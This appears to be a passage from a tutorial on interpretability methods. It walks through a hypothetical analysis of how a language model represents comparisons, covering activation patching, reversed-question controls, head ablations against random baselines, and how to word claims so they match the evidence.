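The test fails if the model's predictions don't reflect the reversal. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17". The correct continuation was a number below 32, but the model predicted larger ones, using the same circuit as when the start year came first. For "1732 is smaller than 17", it used different heads and MLP blocks and repeated 32.

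Even if the direction follows the answer, it may hold the position of the chosen item, which the model later turns into a word, rather than the word itself. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, separates these possibilities in multiple-choice questions by changing both the position of the right option and the letters that label the options. A patch that carries the position should make the model give the letter at that position in the base prompt, while a patch that carries the letter should make it give the source prompt's letter. DAS distinguished the two in many layers.

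In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) used a task much like the invented one. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers and patched activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into a prompt with 3 and 10. The model answered 3, so the patch had carried over the position of the larger number instead of the number 60. However, they asked only for the maximum, so the patched activations could represent either "the first number is larger" or "answer with the first number". Asking for the minimum would help to tell which.

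Another control removes the part of the direction that lies along the difference between the output directions for "first" and "second". *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) applies this control to directions that make a model choose a different tool. If the patch still works without that part, it does not depend on directly raising the score of the answer word. The patch might still carry the answer's position, so this control cannot replace the reversed question.

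If, in all three families, the answer changes in the first kind of pair and stays the same in the second, the direction represents the comparison. Some later part of the model must then combine it with the question to produce the answer.

### Which heads write the comparison

The researchers next use half of the number questions to find the eight attention heads that contribute most to the difference along the direction. On the remaining questions, they replace these heads' outputs with averages in both the source and base runs, then patch along the direction again. The patch can now transfer only the part of the difference that comes from other components.

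| Family | Effect before | Reduction | Effect after | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 3.2 | 61% | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Dates | 2.8 | 57% | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Weights | 2.6 | 9% | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The random heads come from the same layers as the eight heads and reduce the effect by 6% on average. Whether 9% is meaningfully more than 6% depends on how much the random sets vary. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) compared five selected heads in GPT-2 Small with 1,000 random sets from the same layers. The selected heads lowered the log probability of the right word in a copying task by 0.412 on held-out prompts. The random sets lowered it by 0.051 on average, and none lowered it as much as the selected heads did.

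Huang also found that a small coding error can invalidate this kind of experiment. GPT-2 combines the outputs of all heads in a layer through one matrix. To remove a head, the code has to set its values to zero before that step. A program that Huang audited did so afterwards, which removed a mixture of all the heads' outputs. Its importance scores had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common.

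The heads may also not be specific to the task. Huang's five heads affected copying slightly more than addition, but the difference was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and it was weaker in a larger run (p = 0.274). In the invented example, weights provide a partial check, because general damage from removing the eight heads should have reduced the effect on weights too. But the heads might do something else that numbers and dates both need, such as reading the digits. The researchers can test this with questions like "Which is even?", which have the same items and answers but require no comparison.

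The dates are years, so the eight heads may simply compare numerals. That wouldn't always work for weights, because 900 is more than 2 but 900 g is less than 2 kg. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) studied comparisons between quantities with units in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. When two lengths were close, two cues (which numeral was larger and which unit was larger) explained 76% of the variance in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences, while the two lengths on a common scale explained only 3.5%. The model seems to have combined these cues without first converting the lengths to the same unit.

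Two further tests could check whether the eight heads compare numerals. If they do, removing them should have a large effect on comparisons of weights in the same unit, such as 83 kg and 47 kg, and a smaller effect on comparisons of dates that depend on the names of months, such as 3 June and 9 May.

The researchers also need to find out what writes the value for weights. If removing another set of heads greatly reduces the effect on weights but hardly changes it on numbers, that is much better evidence of separate writers than the 9% alone. Without such a result, backup heads might have hidden the role of the original eight.

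The components that write the direction might not be attention heads. In Qwen, Hindupur and colleagues found that one attention head brings the first number to the position of the second, and neurons in two MLP blocks then compare the two numbers. Some neurons in the first block respond only to certain ranges of numbers. Neurons in the second combine these partial comparisons and write the result along one direction. A search limited to attention heads would have missed the comparison. In the invented example, the eight heads leave 39% of the effect unexplained on numbers and 43% on dates, and MLP blocks may supply much of that.

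### Which heads read it

Finally, the researchers change the value along the direction in the input to one later head at a time and measure the effect on the answer. The same five heads account for most of the effect in all three families.

Numbers and dates therefore resemble the two families in model A from the earlier comparison, and weights resemble the second family in model B. So the model shares reading across all three families and writing between numbers and dates.

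As in model A, the eight heads may only pass on results from separate earlier components, and the five readers may do only part of the remaining computation. The answer depends on both the comparison and the question, and these experiments do not show where the model combines them. Repeating the reader test on reversed questions would show whether the same five heads are involved in answering those.

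Published studies have found similar mixtures of shared and separate parts. Hanna, Liu and Variengien kept only GPT-2's circuit for completing a range of years and tested it on a sequence of increasing years. It recovered 67.8% of the model's performance, and adding one MLP block and two heads raised this to 90.3%. *Weight Patching* reports the same division of labour between heads and neurons across six instruction-following tasks, but restoring the neurons found on one task usually helped that task most.

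### What a feature comparison could change

A feature comparison could show what the eight heads write. Suppose they activate a "first number is greater" feature on numbers and a "first year is later" feature on dates. Swapping the two features would help show whether this is only feature splitting. If the swap changes the answer even at normal activation levels, the heads may serve a different function in each family. The claim of shared writing would then have to be limited to "the same heads supply the value".

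For weights, the comparison could reveal separate features for numerals and units, which would support the explanation based on cues. It could also show that other heads write the same feature that the eight heads write for numbers. The families would then share a more specific representation than the direction alone can establish, even though different heads write it.

The researchers should choose features by their effect on the answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, removed sets of 16 features while Gemma-2-9B-Instruct judged statements under an instruction to deceive. Removing features that aligned with a truth direction and ranked highly for their estimated effect on the answer changed 13% of answers. Removing features that ranked highly only for alignment changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. If the researchers compared only the features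 closest to their direction, they could miss the ones that affect the answer.

### What each result permits

| Result | Permitted sentence | Sentence not permitted | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers: 3.2 against 4.0 for the whole state | Patching along this direction reproduces 80% of the whole-state effect on number questions. | This is the model's representation of "greater than". | Remove the value along the direction, and patch in other families |
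| Dates: 2.8 against 3.8; weights: 2.6 against 3.7 | The direction is a causal handle in all three families. | The model compares numbers, dates and weights in the same way. | Reverse the question |
| Patches follow the comparison | The value along the direction indicates which item is greater, whichever question the prompt asks. | The same components make the comparison in every family. | Remove the heads that write the value |
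| Removing eight heads: 61%, 57% and 9% | These heads supply most of the transferred effect on numbers and years, but little on weights. | These heads perform the comparison. | Find the writers for weights, and trace the eight heads' inputs |
| The same five readers | The same five heads use the value in all three families. | The three families share one mechanism. | Test the readers on reversed questions, and compare features |

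### Where to stop

Someone who only wants to steer answers on similar prompts can stop after the transfer test. The claim should then cover only the choice between "first" and "second", because the direction might encode the answer.

For a researcher with little time, the best place to stop is after the reversed question. It requires new prompts but no search for heads or circuits, and it rules out the simplest alternative explanation. A suitable claim would be:

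> In this model, a direction fitted on number comparisons also changes answers about years and weights. Its value depends on which item is greater, even when the question is reversed. We did not test which components compute or use this value, so the three kinds of comparison may have separate mechanisms.

Patching tests only whether a direction is sufficient to change answers, so "changes answers" is a safer claim than "the model uses this direction". Hindupur and colleagues limit most of their claims in the same way.

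Adding "may" to a claim that is stronger than the evidence supports does not fix it. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of papers with the evidence in them, and scored "may encode" as the same claim as "encodes". They also warn against writing "the circuit" or "the mechanism", which can suggest that no other exists.

A researcher who extends the analysis to the heads can claim shared reading in three families and shared writing in two, but should also state what the claim assumes. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, recommend listing the assumptions, testing at least one, and explaining how the conclusion would change if they were wrong. None of the ten papers they first audited had a section devoted to such assumptions.

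One assumption here is that no backup heads compensated when the researchers removed the eight writers. They can test this by repeating the ablation on weights while holding the later heads at their original outputs. If the reduction rises from 9% to about 60%, weights share the writers too. If it stays near 9%, the evidence for separate writing is stronger. Either way, the result for the five readers holds.
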